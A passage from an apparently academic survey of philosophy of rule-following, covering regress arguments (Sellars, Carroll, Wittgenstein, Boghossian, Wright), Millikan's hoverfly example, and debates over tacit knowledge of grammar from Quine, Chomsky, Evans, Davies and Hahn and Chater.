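An English speaker can learn Finnish from a grammar book without starting a regress, because he already knows English. The argument therefore concerns first languages. English can serve as its own metalanguage, with words such as "noun" and "plural", but a child would have to understand English before she could use a statement of its rules in English.

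The second premise is the most open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following an earlier survey by Boghossian, distinguishes a Sellarsian view, on which linguistic meaning comes before the content of thought, from a Gricean view, on which thought comes first. On the Gricean view, a child might grasp a rule such as "say 'red' when you see something red" in thought, without a sentence. But to use this rule, she must already be able to judge that the thing in front of her is red. If making that judgement is also a matter of obeying a rule, she must first grasp that rule in an earlier thought, and the regress starts again in thought. To avoid it, a Gricean has to say that people use their most basic concepts without obeying rules they have put to themselves.

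If children are born with an inner language, the fifth step fails, because nobody has to learn that language. But using it is then another skill that children have without first understanding a statement of its rules.

Sellars considers replacing "obey" with "conform to". This stops the regress, because a child can conform to rules she has never heard of. But it leaves the rules with no part in explaining what she says. Sellars wanted to keep the idea that she speaks as she does because of the system of rules, and later in his paper he explains how to keep it.

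### The Tortoise's notebook and the worker's table

About sixty years before Sellars, Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, described a similar difficulty about inference. The Tortoise gives Achilles three sentences from a proof in Euclid to write in a notebook. In modern wording they are:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
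- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept the missing conditional as a further premise, C, and the Tortoise agrees. But the move to Z then depends on another conditional, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, calling it D, and then asks for E. Some months later Achilles' notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

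Carroll leaves the reader to find the moral. The Tortoise grants every premise Achilles asks for but never draws a conclusion from them. Writing a rule of inference down as another premise gives him one more sentence to reason from, but he still has to do the reasoning. Anyone who gets from premises A and B to conclusion Z must at some point draw the conclusion without first consulting a statement that the inference is allowed. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

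Sellars's learner can't begin, because every lesson requires an earlier one. An inborn language would get a child past this regress, but it wouldn't help the Tortoise, who already understands every sentence in the notebook and still can't finish the argument.

Wittgenstein points out that people can interpret a stated rule in different ways. His worker with the table finds the right building stone by reading straight across from the sign to the picture, but people could also read a table diagonally. Someone might add a diagram of arrows to show how to read it. The worker could misread the arrows too, and would then need a rule for reading arrows. Kripke's sceptic likewise argued that people could interpret the word "count" in different ways.

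In section 198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein concludes that an interpretation hangs in the air along with what it interprets and can't support it. In section 201 he adds that if any action could be interpreted as according with a rule, it could also be interpreted as conflicting with it, so there would be neither accord nor conflict. He infers that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call "following the rule" and "going against it" in particular cases. The essay *The Paradox in PU § 201* reads him as attacking the idea that understanding always needs an interpretation between words and their meaning.

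This reading is common, but Lane rejects it in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, arguing that section 201 undermines itself and so can't be a statement against any definite theory of rule-following. Lane may be right about what Wittgenstein was doing, but the argument about the table doesn't depend on that, because a worker who needed a further diagram for every diagram would never fetch a stone.

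### What follows from the regresses

Each of these arguments refutes the claim that following a rule always requires first understanding a statement of it and working out from the statement what to do. To follow "500 grams", even the cook has to be able to read, and she doesn't read by consulting a second page about how to read the first. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, makes a similar point about definitions. We may be able to define some of the properties we judge things to have, and use the definitions as formulas. But the definitions mention further properties, and to avoid a regress there must be some, perhaps crimson or smooth, that we judge without a definition.

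To conclude that some rule-following isn't conscious, we also need the premise that the child's first words, the cook's reading and the step from A and B to Z are cases of following a rule at all. Someone could reply that they are only habits, and that rule-following proper rests on a layer of habit. The premise is plausible, since a child who calls a lemon "red" has made a mistake, and so has a student who concludes that it rained from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is wet". But it needs its own defence, because the regresses don't establish it.

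The arguments give no reason to doubt that people consciously follow rules, as a solicitor may do for most of her working day. They also don't show that any particular rule has to be tacit. A foreign student of English learns from a book to add an "s" to the verb after "she", and for a while he does it by remembering the book. A linguist could write him a rule for almost any feature of English, and he could obey it. But he can't obey all his rules this way at once, because he always needs some other skills to understand and apply the rules he is consciously following.

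The regresses also leave open what the unstated part consists of. It could be a representation in the brain, a set of dispositions, or an ability that exists only among people who share a practice.

### Following a rule by intending to

A defender of conscious following might appeal to intentions instead of statements. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* describes as intuitive the view that a person follows a rule if and only if she intends to act in accordance with it and then acts on that intention. Boghossian calls this the Intention View and finds it in the earlier writings of the British philosopher Crispin Wright. Intentions can be general, so someone who intends to add whenever she sees "+" has an intention that covers sums she has never met. Kripke's sceptic said that no fact about her could cover those sums. The sceptic will ask how her intention came to be about addition. Boghossian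 thinks the defender may reasonably refuse to explain this in other terms, as long as thoughts don't get their content from rules that the thinker follows.

The view fits the email rule very well, but it fits less well where people follow rules they can't specify. Most people regulate their conduct by moral rules of some kind, but it is controversial whether those rules concern duties, consequences or a confused mixture of the two. If we intended to conform to them, we would expect to know more precisely what they were. Defenders of the view can answer that some intentions are tacit. Boghossian says nobody has yet given a satisfactory account of tacit intentions, but that the idea isn't clearly hopeless.

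His main objection would stand even if someone gave one. Suppose he intends to answer every email as soon as he receives it, and one arrives. His intention doesn't mention this particular email, so to act on it he has to think, however briefly, that he has just received this email, and conclude that he should answer it. This inference relies on a rule of its own, roughly "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". On the Intention View, he follows this second rule by intending to conform to it. But the second intention is as general as the first, so applying it takes another inference, which relies on a rule that he must also intend to follow, and so on without end, so he never answers the email.

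Boghossian sets the difficulty out as five claims that can't all be true:

1. People can follow rules.
2. To follow a rule is to act on one's acceptance of it.
3. To accept a rule is to have an intention, or some similar mental state, with the general rule as its content.
4. To act on such a state in particular circumstances, one has to infer what the rule calls for in them.
5. To infer something is to follow a rule.

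He distinguishes this from Carroll's puzzle, which he takes to be about how we could justify our rules of inference. His own puzzle also arises for bad rules. The student who reasons badly about the wet grass is still following a rule, but the Intention View implies that he can't follow even a bad one.

Boghossian thinks the third claim is the only one we can plausibly reject without falling into scepticism. Rejecting the first would be self-undermining, because we would have reached that conclusion by deduction, which involves following rules. The second is hardly more than a definition of "following a rule", the fourth seems to him almost a platitude, and the fifth seems to be part of the idea of deductive inference. His conclusion covers only the most fundamental cases. A person can still follow the email rule by intending to, as long as she doesn't follow every rule of inference that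 way.

If accepting a basic rule doesn't consist in having the rule in mind, the obvious alternative is that it consists in having a disposition, since a person doesn't have to infer anything to do what she is disposed to do. Boghossian rejects this partly because of Kripke's objections about finitude and error. He adds that when someone follows a rule of inference, her acceptance of the rule explains why she is disposed to draw a given conclusion. Since nothing explains itself, he concludes that accepting the rule can't be the same as having the disposition.

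This last argument is weaker than the others, because a dispositionalist can say that accepting the rule is a general disposition that explains a particular one. If someone tends to draw conclusions of this form from whatever premises she believes, that tendency explains why she is inclined to draw this conclusion from these premises.

Boghossian argues that moving the rule below the person's awareness doesn't help. If some part of her brain represents the general rule, it must infer what the rule requires in the case at hand, and the regress begins again. If it represents no rule, we are left with only her dispositions. Wright (2012) broadly agrees, at least where the aim is to explain reasoning that a person does and can be aware of doing. Boghossian ends by suggesting that we might have to reject the fourth claim. We would then accept, without further explanation, that a general rule can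 be someone's reason for acting even though she infers nothing from it, but he isn't sure that this makes sense.

### Wright on following a rule blindly

Wright (2007), in *Rule-Following Without Reasons*, came close to the same conclusion five years before Boghossian's chapter appeared, but from a different starting point. He begins with section 219 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says "I obey the rule blindly", and asks what "blindly" means there. His question differs from that of Kripke's sceptic. Wright (2012) separates the problem of how I can tell which rule I follow from that of how I can tell what a rule I grasp requires of me in a given case, and blindness concerns the second problem.

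Sometimes a person can work out what a rule requires. In chess, a player may castle, moving king and rook together, if neither piece has moved, the squares between them are empty, and the opponent attacks neither the king nor those squares. Someone who knows this rule checks that the conditions are met and concludes that she may castle. Wright calls this the modus ponens model of rule-following, after the inference from "if P then Q" and P to Q. In this model, understanding the rule is separate from taking in the circumstances. A person who has never heard of castling can see that the squares are empty, and a player who understands the rule may still castle illegally because she has forgotten that she moved her king earlier.

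On this model, the rule for the word "red" would be "if x is ..., it is correct to call x 'red'", and a speaker would apply it by noticing that x meets the condition. But only "red" could fill the gap, so she would need to have the concept already in order to use the rule. Wright follows Wittgenstein in thinking that, for a wide class of concepts, having the concept consists in being able to use the word. If so, she must already be able to use the word before she can make the judgement that was supposed to give her a reason for using it.

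Following a rule blindly, in Wright's sense, therefore means following it without such a reason. A good chess player who castles without a moment's thought isn't following the castling rule blindly, because she could cite the rule and the position as her reasons. A speaker who calls a tomato red has nothing comparable to cite. She knows the rule for "red", but Wright says that in such a case "the knowledge is the competence", rather than a separate state that guides it. Since all rule-following includes some of these basic cases, the chess player also follows rules blindly when she recognises an empty square.

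One could reply that the concept does not depend on the word. Babies seem to tell colours apart before they can speak, and if that is enough to have the concept of red, the rule for the word "red" is easy to state and use. Wright foresees a reply like this. He thinks that even if the concept came first, people would have to apply some concepts without relying on others, and so would apply those blindly. He leaves open whether that would count as following a rule.

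People do give a reason for thinking a thing is red, namely that it looks red. Wright answers that if the look is a premise, the speaker also needs the premise that things with that look are red, which brings back the discarded model. The only alternative he can see is the philosopher John McDowell's view that experience already has concepts in it and so can support a judgement directly. Wright doubts this view because it seems to exclude the experience of animals and infants, and because it is hard to explain how an experience acquires its concepts before anyone has judged anything.

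Wright accepts that in basic cases we are "not really guided by" anything. He still calls this following a rule because a basic judgement is possible only for a rational creature, it involves intentionality, and the person who makes it is willing to accept correction. These are real differences between a speaker and a sugar cube, but they don't explain how the rule for "red", rather than some slightly different rule, plays a part in producing what she says. On Wright's reading, Wittgenstein thought no such explanation was needed.

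### Sellars's bees

Sellars did try to give one. He thought philosophers had assumed that a piece of behaviour can fit a larger pattern in only two ways, either because the agent intends the pattern or by accident. In the case of language, the first option leads to the regress, and on the second the rules explain nothing.

His counterexample is a honeybee that comes back from a clover field and performs a dance of turns and wiggles, from which other bees can find the field. The bee has no plan of the dance in mind. Yet it would be wrong to say that a given wiggle has nothing to do with the dance as a whole. Sellars explains the connection in three steps:

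1. Some bees first perform the dance, and at this stage none of their movements occurs because of the pattern.
2. Having nervous wiring that produces this pattern helps bees to survive.
3. Through heredity and natural selection, all bees come to have such wiring.

After the third step, we can truly say that a bee makes each wiggle because of that wiggle's place in the dance, though the bee still doesn't intend the dance. The pattern helps explain the wiggle because earlier bees performed the dance and benefited. A bee from the first step might have had the same wiring and made the same movements, so the two bees differ only in their histories.

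Sellars calls such behaviour *pattern-governed* and distinguishes it from behaviour that obeys a rule. His definition, from a 1974 passage quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, covers learning as well as evolution. An agent's behaviour is pattern-governed if it shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and extinguished tendencies to depart from it, and not because anyone acted intending to produce it.

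Sellars suggested in 1954 thinking of a single animal as a series of short-lived animals, each of which inherits its habits from the one before. New ways of behaving then correspond to mutations, and the psychologists' law of effect, that animals tend to repeat what has brought them reward, corresponds to natural selection. A small child, for example, calls all sorts of things "red". Adults smile at some of these attempts and not at others, and after a while she says it mostly of red things. On Sellars's account, she now calls a tomato "red" because of the place this has in the practice of speaking English, though she has never thought about the practice. Whether training a computer program is selection in this sense is a separate question.

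The parents can have the rule in mind even if the child can't. Sellars distinguishes rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, and although the clock can't obey that rule, the clockmaker can act on it. Parents can act on the rule that a child ought to say "red" of red things. They learnt their own first words the same way she does, so relying on them doesn't restart the regress. Once she has enough language to understand a statement of a rule, she can obey rules too. Her obedience then depends on pattern-governed behaviour, such as her grasp of the words in the statement.

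This is a good answer to the regress, but it leaves much to explain. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars accounts for meaning by the rule-governed moves and transitions an expression takes part in, but doesn't clearly explain what these are. Pattern-governed behaviour is also much more common than what we would ordinarily call following a rule. Each contraction of a heart chamber occurs because of its place in the heartbeat, in the same sense that the wiggle occurs because of the dance. Sellars could accept this, since he doesn't equate being pattern-governed with obeying a rule, but then he has to say what else tacit rule-following requires.

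A further question is which pattern governs the child's use of "red". The adults have rewarded the child only finitely many times, and the uses they rewarded fit infinitely many rules for the word, just as a person's past sums fit both plus and quus.

### Whether a history of selection picks out one rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that selection does pick out one rule among those that fit. She agrees with Kripke that dispositions can't do it. On her view, to mean to follow a rule is to have following it as a purpose. She argues that people's most basic purposes can't be ones they represent to themselves, because a representation would need a further rule for its use. She takes these purposes to be biological, like a heart's. A heart's purpose is to pump blood because hearts have persisted by doing so. Hearts also make noise,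 but that isn't their purpose, because it doesn't explain why there are still hearts.

Her main example is a fly. Male hoverflies hover in one spot and dart after passing females. Two biologists, Collett and Land, found that a male doesn't fly towards the female but turns so as to intercept her. Females are all about the same size, so he first detects one at about 0.7 metres, and they cruise at about 8 metres a second. He himself accelerates at a steady 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Given these constants, the right turn depends only on where her image is on his retina and how fast it is moving:

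turn = angle of the image − (1/10 × angular velocity of the image) ± 180°

The angle is in degrees from the centre of the retina and the velocity in degrees per second. If the image is at 60° and moves at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the fly should turn through 130° in the opposite direction. Millikan calls this the proximal hoverfly rule because it concerns what happens at the fly's eye. She thinks it very unlikely that the fly represents the rule internally and calculates with it.

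Suppose no male hoverfly has ever seen a female whose image moved clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. Then every successful chase also fits Millikan's "quoverfly rule", which is the same as the hoverfly rule except that the male does nothing in particular for images in that range. Millikan denies that this is the male's rule, because earlier males caught females by turning according to the formula, and the exception contributed nothing to their success. Similarly, a red coat lined with fur keeps its owner warm because of the fur, and mentioning the colour adds nothing to the explanation.

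Suppose that all normal males have a blind spot for images in that range and never react to them. The quoverfly rule now fits their dispositions as well as their past behavior, so Kripke's dispositionalist would have to say that they follow it. According to Millikan, they still don't, because no male ever left offspring by failing to react. A fly with the blind spot has the purpose of turning by the formula but fails to fulfill it. A blind hoverfly also has this purpose, although he has no disposition to turn by the formula. Her account therefore allows a whole species to have a built-in tendency to err, which most dispositional accounts cannot do.

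She extends this to learning. Natural selection has given rats a mechanism that makes them avoid the taste of anything they ate within a few hours before falling ill. A rat that eats soap and then falls ill acquires the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, and even if the soap was harmless and an infection made the rat ill. An animal can therefore follow a new rule that benefits neither it nor its species.

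Millikan points out that her argument assumes a distinction in nature between natural and artificial properties, which she takes for granted as part of common sense. The argument needs this distinction because it requires that the quoverfly rule really be the formula plus an exception, and not just look that way in our vocabulary. Lewis used much the same distinction against quus, so a reader who doubted it there has as much reason to doubt it here.

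The fly's evolutionary history also supports more than one rule. Males will chase pebbles, distant birds and almost anything else whose image has about the right size and speed. A male that darts after a pebble follows the proximal rule correctly but fails to follow what Millikan calls the distal rule, "if you see a female, catch it". She accepts both rules, the first as a means to the second, but rejects "chase everything that makes an image half a degree wide" because only the chases that ended with a female produced offspring. But only the chases that ended with a fertile female produced offspring, so by this reasoning the rule might as well be "catch a fertile female". Whether a male that catches an infertile female has succeeded depends on which rule we choose. Millikan replies to difficulties of this kind that we should look for the most immediate explanation of how the turning mechanism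 came to do its job, which she thinks involves only catching females. She may be right, but the record of who bred with whom doesn't settle which explanation we should prefer, so that remains a judgement.

A closely related difficulty is the *disjunction problem*, which is to explain why a state that both flies and pebbles can cause is about flies and not about flies-or-pebbles. The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University took it as accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the problem. The blogger disagreed, and thought that theories such as Millikan's had made important progress.

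Because Millikan derives every purpose from history, a perfect copy of a hoverfly that came together by chance would have no purposes. It would dart after females as well as any other male, but it wouldn't be following the hoverfly rule, and it couldn't make a mistake. Sellars's first bees are in the same position. Those who think what an agent is doing now must depend on what it is like now will find this hard to believe.

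The account is also much less definite about people than about flies. No one's ancestors survived by adding 68 and 57, so if a person has the purpose of adding, she must have acquired it by learning, as the rat acquired its aversion to soap. We can say what the rat's learning mechanism is for and work out the new rule from that. To do the same for a child learning arithmetic, we would need to know which general ways of learning natural selection favoured in humans, and why they worked. If Millikan is right, those facts make it true that the child means plus and not quus, but nobody can yet say in detail what they are.

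## Tacit knowledge of a rule as a cause inside the agent

Millikan looked for an agent's rule in the history of the mechanism that produces its behaviour. The test of causal role is whether something in the mechanism as it is now corresponds to the rule. Philosophers and linguists have long disagreed about what "corresponds" should mean, mostly in debates about native speakers and their grammar.

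### Fitting, guiding and the Danish schoolboys

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguishes fitting a rule from being guided by it. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule truly describes it. For Quine, a rule guides behaviour only if it is a cause of that behaviour and the person knows the rule and can state it.

Quine imagines two schools in Denmark. Boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and boys at the other learn it from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that the two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that exactly the same strings of words count as English sentences under both, though he admits that the real books differ at some points. In the end all the boys sound alike. Both grammars fit the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both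 also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them, except through a few scraps they remember from school.

Two grammars that allow exactly the same sentences can still divide a sentence into different parts. For example, both could allow the phrases "old", "very old", "very very old" and so on. Under one grammar, we start with "old" and put "very" in front of what we have, as often as we like. The parts of "very very old" are then "very" and "very old". Under the other, we string together any number of "very"s, or none, and then add "old", so the parts are "very very" and "old". Linguists draw these divisions as tree diagrams. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that only one such tree is right, and that it reflects rules that native speakers somehow have in mind.

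Quine agrees that speakers must have some habit of building sentences in a treelike way, because they can produce endlessly many. He thinks the claim that speakers have rules is too obvious to need arguing if it only means that they didn't learn each sentence separately. He questions the further claim that a speaker unconsciously prefers one set of rules to an equivalent set. If any equivalent grammar would be hopelessly complicated, as a defender of this claim might say, linguists could look for the simplest grammar that fits, as they always had, and there would be no further question about which grammar the speaker has in mind. The question only arises if there are at least two manageable grammars, and then we need evidence to choose between them.

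A speaker's judgements about which strings are sentences can't show which of several equivalent grammars she follows, because those grammars agree about every string. Quine therefore asks for some other difference in what she is disposed to do in observable circumstances. For example, she might be willing to make some transformations of a sentence, or inferences from it, but not others. He thinks that simply asking her which grammar is hers wouldn't help. But he doesn't claim that the evidence can't exist, and he says that an inquiry might convince him.

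This demand for evidence is fair, but Quine's definition of guiding is harder to defend. It requires both that the rule is a cause and that the agent can state it, and Quine doesn't explain why guiding needs both. A boy from Jespersen's school might forget every rule he was taught by the time he is middle-aged, and still speak English as he did before because of the lasting effects of the lessons. By Quine's definition, the rules stopped guiding him when he forgot them, even if nothing changed in how he produces sentences.

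### Chomsky's appeal to the best theory

Chomsky answers that we should decide which rules a speaker has the same way we decide other scientific questions. Hahn and Chater, loosely following his *Knowledge of Language* (1986), hold that we may say a person follows a rule if our best theory of what she is doing, given the available evidence, includes a mental representation of that rule. Any kind of evidence may count.

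Chomsky has argued that facts about Japanese can bear on the grammar of people who speak only English. A child born in London could have learnt Japanese if she had grown up in Tokyo, so the principles children bring to learning a language must work for both. If children could learn a proposed grammar of English only by using principles that would make Japanese unlearnable, this counts against the grammar, however well it fits English. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* distinguishes the claim that speakers know the rules of their own language from the more general claim that they know the principles of *universal grammar*, which all human languages are supposed to share. Chomsky's argument uses the general claim as evidence about which rules English speakers know.

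Quine doubted evidence of this kind. Someone who reports that every language has subjects and predicates may only have shown that he can translate English subjects and predicates into every language. Several equivalent grammars can describe each language, so whether two languages share a principle may depend on which grammars we chose for them. This is a serious problem for any single comparison, but less serious if many languages and many observations of children all support the same choice, because it would then be hard to attribute the agreement to the linguist's habits of translation.

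Another problem is that a grammar might be the best theory of which strings are English sentences and still explain little about how anyone produces them. Hahn and Chater complain that Chomsky moves too quickly from the grammar to the speaker's mind, and shows no interest in the additional data that psychologists use to choose between theories of how the mind works.

### Evans's hundred sentences

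In 1981, the British philosopher Gareth Evans described data of the kind Quine had asked for. He imagined a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are a hundred sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Fb" that Harry is bald, and "Ga" that John is happy.

We can state what the sentences mean in at least two ways:

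- The *sentence list* has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. One of them is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- The *word theory* has twenty-one axioms. Ten give the person each name denotes, and ten give the condition under which each predicate applies to something. The last is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the person its name denotes.

All hundred axioms on the sentence list follow from the word theory, so the two are extensionally equivalent. A speaker could understand sentences she has never heard without tacitly knowing the word theory, because the sentence list also gives their meanings and she might tacitly know the list instead.

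Evans instead identifies tacit knowledge with sets of dispositions. A speaker tacitly knows the sentence list if she has a hundred separate dispositions, each to interpret one sentence correctly. She tacitly knows the word theory if she has twenty dispositions that work in pairs. When she hears "Fa", she exercises the ones for "F" and "a". She can never exercise the one for "a" alone, because she only makes judgements about whole sentences.

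He uses "disposition" in a strong sense. For her, having a disposition for "a" means having a single state that helps explain her response to all ten sentences containing "a". Without this requirement, anyone who understood the hundred sentences would count as having the twenty dispositions, even if she had learnt each sentence as an unbroken sound.

Evans thinks the decisive way to tell the two speakers apart would be to trace the causes of their understanding in the brain, but that we could also get very good evidence from how they learn. Suppose a speaker understands the twenty-five sentences made from the names a to e and the predicates F to J. She then hears a new name, f, in the sentences "Ff" and "Gf", in circumstances that make their meaning clear. If she has a state for each word, she already has the states for H, I and J, and the two examples can give her one for f. She should then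 understand only three more sentences, "Hf", "If" and "Jf", without having heard them. If she has a separate disposition for each sentence, there is no reason why learning two sentences should give her three more. Evans accepts that extra assumptions could explain why it did, but it would remain a mystery why she came to understand exactly those three.

Brain damage can provide similar evidence. Suppose that after a stroke she no longer understands "Fa" but still understands "Fb". Her understanding of "Fb" suggests that her state for "F" is intact and that she has lost the one for "a". If so, she should no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing "a". If she instead had a hundred separate dispositions, one for each sentence, losing the one for "Fa" would give us no reason to expect her to lose those for the other nine sentences containing "a".

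Evans also mentions experiments on how people hear sentences. In one kind, listeners report where in a sentence they heard a click. Their mistakes may reveal where they hear one part of the sentence end and another begin. A test like this might help decide whether a speaker hears "very very old" as "very" plus "very old" or as "very very" plus "old".

This evidence is good only if the speaker understands the new sentences without working them out. A clever person who had learnt each sentence separately could notice that "Hf" contains parts she has met elsewhere and use them to work out its meaning. With that condition, Evans meets Quine's demand, because two speakers can agree about every sentence of a language and still differ observably in how they gain and lose the ability to understand sentences.

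His account also avoids the regress that Boghossian found in the idea that we follow every rule by having it in mind. The speaker is in a state that makes her take sentences containing "a" to be about John, and she doesn't consult the axiom "a denotes John" to infer what to do. But the state doesn't explain much by itself. As Evans points out, we can say that ten abilities have one explanation without saying what it is. He thinks we explain her grasp of "Hf" by citing the earlier sentences in which she met "H" and "f", and that we need something like the word theory to show that the new sentence uses them in the same way.

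### Twenty states for twenty-one axioms

Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but asks why it should lead us to adopt the word theory. We could keep the sentence list and add a remark about causes that doesn't mention meaning, such as that one state of the nervous system is involved in the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "a".

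A defender of Evans can reply by adding an eleventh predicate, "P", which means "is tall". From the axiom "a denotes John", we can predict that once the speaker has learnt "P", she will take "Pa" to mean that John is tall. We can't predict this from the sentence list and the remark about causes, because the list doesn't include "Pa" and the remark doesn't specify what the shared state contributes. If we add that this state connects "a" with John, we have restated the axiom.

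Wright also objects that Evans's definitions of the dispositions are circular. Evans defines having the disposition for "a" as judging "Fa" correctly if one also has the disposition for "F", and he defines having the disposition for "F" in the same way, in terms of the disposition for "a". Wright grants that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, but he wants to know what each disposition is a disposition to do, and when. Perhaps the best reply is to describe all twenty together, by how they combine to produce a hundred judgements. We can describe the parts of a lock this way, though none of them does anything useful alone.

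His strongest objection is that the word theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans gives the speaker only twenty states. No state corresponds to the axiom about combining names with predicates, because someone who has the twenty states already knows what to do with the combinations. If axioms are meant to describe dispositions, this one is redundant, yet the theory needs it.

Martin Davies took up this problem in 1987 and proposed a common-cause condition. Where a theory derives the meanings of several sentences from a single axiom, a single state of the speaker should help cause her understanding of all of them. The word theory uses the combining axiom for every sentence, so it describes her correctly only if a single state helps cause her understanding of all hundred sentences.

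A rival to the word theory has twenty axioms and includes the combining rule in the axiom for each predicate, for instance "a sentence that joins a name to 'F' is true if and only if the person named is bald". It gives the same hundred meanings, and Evans's evidence about learning and losing words fits it just as well, because it too has a separate axiom for each word. Davies adds evidence about how a speaker revises her understanding.

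Suppose the people around her begin to use these sentences about the past, so that "Fa" now means that John used to be bald, and she picks this up from sentences containing "F" and "G". If a single state governs how she combines names with predicates, a change in that state should affect all hundred sentences, so she should start to hear "Ha" as being about the past too. If she combines names with each predicate separately, she will have to adjust the other eight predicates one at a time.

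The same reasoning applies to "double the number" and "add the number to itself", which no series of cards could distinguish. If a man doubles numbers by adding them to themselves, an injury that stops him from adding should also stop him from doubling. If he doubles from a memorised table, the injury need not stop him from doubling. But common causes won't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who can accept everything we find out about the man's inner states and still ask why they amount to adding rather than quadding.

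Wright suggests a looser connection between a theory and the states of a speaker. To understand how pigeons find their way home, he would first write a program that computes which way to fly from what a pigeon can sense. Scientists would then investigate how the bird embodies such a program. The bird's states needn't correspond one to one with the program's instructions. The looser connection avoids the puzzle about the twenty-first axiom but makes it harder to tell which of two equivalent programs a bird or a speaker embodies. Wright says that "embody" urgently needs to be explained.

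### Whether the cause must be a statement of the rule

Evans and Davies require only that the inner cause have the right structure. Hahn and Chater, who use "rule" more narrowly, also require it to be a statement of the rule that the agent's mental procedures use. In their view, the agent need not be conscious of this statement, so they reject Quine's condition that she must be able to state the rule herself.

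They also correct the American philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 1980 that the content of a rule must function causally in producing the behaviour. They say that the representation, rather than the content, has to function as a cause, because the content is just the regularity, and an agent can exploit a regularity in more than one way.

Their example is the English past tense. Most verbs add "-ed", but some irregular verbs come in families, such as "sing/sang" and "ring/rang", and people extend these patterns to invented verbs such as "spling". A speaker might have a general rule, "add -ed", together with special rules that describe the sounds of the irregular families. Alternatively, she might have no rules and merely remember verbs she has heard. When she met a new verb, she would find the known verb that sounds most like it and copy how it forms its past tense. She would say "splang"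 because "spling" sounds like "sing", and "plipped" because "plip" sounds like "clip".

Copying the nearest example can work as well as following the rules because verbs that sound alike tend to form their past tenses alike. A speaker who copies benefits from this regularity without having a rule that states it. Hahn and Chater therefore warn against inferring an inner rule from a regularity. The inference is tempting because, once we have described a pattern, we can easily suppose that our description is also in the agent's head and call that a psychological theory.

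To choose between the two accounts, we have to look beyond the past tenses a speaker produces. Learning a rule and storing examples may take different amounts of time, make different verbs hard, and differ in how well they cope with mistakes in what the learner hears. Rules also extend easily to cases very unlike those already learned. A speaker with the general rule can add "-ed" to a verb that resembles nothing she knows, while a speaker who copies must use the most similar verb she has stored, which may be irregular.

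German noun gender is a real case of a known regularity with an unknown mechanism. Every German noun is masculine, feminine or neuter, and people used to think this was largely arbitrary. Linguists and computer modellers then found that the sound of a noun does much to determine its gender. Hahn and Chater accept that this explains something about German. But speakers might store individual nouns, abstract patterns covering families of similar nouns, or a set of rules, and the discovery doesn't show which.

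### The problem of levels

A *production system* is a program made up entirely of "if this, do that" rules. Such systems can carry out any computation that a computer can, so someone could rewrite the copying program as a production system and claim that the speaker follows rules after all. Conversely, people have built production systems out of networks of simple artificial neurons. Hahn and Chater conclude that anyone who says an agent's behaviour is based on rules must specify the level of description at which this is meant to hold. Biologists face a similar choice when they describe an animal in terms of brain regions, neurons or chemical transmitters.

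This warning weakens the claim that an agent follows some rules or other more than it weakens a claim about a particular rule. The rewritten copying program contains instructions such as "compare the new verb with each stored verb" and "use the pattern of the closest one", but it doesn't contain "add -ed". So a speaker who copies still doesn't follow the rule "add -ed".

A speaker whose brain is built to compare sounds and copy, without any statement of this procedure, doesn't follow the rule "copy the nearest verb" in Hahn and Chater's sense. But a speaker who has a stored statement of "add -ed" also needs a procedure for applying it, and that procedure can't always depend on another stored statement, or Boghossian's regress would begin again. A computer avoids the regress because engineers build its most basic operations into the hardware. Hahn and Chater can say the same about brains if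 they accept that the procedures for using a representation may not themselves be guided by one.

Hahn and Chater apply their account to the neural networks of the 1990s and find no good candidate for a stated rule. A network's inputs and outputs are representations, but every theory of behaviour includes representations of inputs and outputs. The units in between record the results of intermediate steps, whereas a rule should govern the steps. The connection strengths, which are the parameters that training adjusts, do govern the steps, but a purely causal account of them seems to be enough. As far as Hahn and Chater know, treating the connection strengths as statements has not let anyone make any further generalisations about a network. By contrast, we can explain an expert system's behaviour by citing its stored rules instead of describing its circuits, and engineers can teach it something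 new by adding a rule.

Evans's condition would be easier for a network to meet, since it requires common causes, not statements of the rule. For the same reason, it is too weak to show that something follows a rule. A sugar cube's chemical structure is a single state that helps explain every case in which it would dissolve, but the cube isn't following the rule "dissolve in water". If we already have reason to think that a speaker follows one of several equivalent rules, we can use Evans's evidence to work out which one. Hahn and Chater's condition excludes the sugar cube, because a cube contains no representation of anything, but they leave open which formats count as statements of a rule.

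### States that the speaker can't reason with

Even if a speaker's brain stores the rules of her grammar, one can object that they aren't her rules, because she can't use them in her thinking. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the fullest account of how the states that store these rules differ from beliefs. He calls them *subdoxastic*, meaning that they help produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves.

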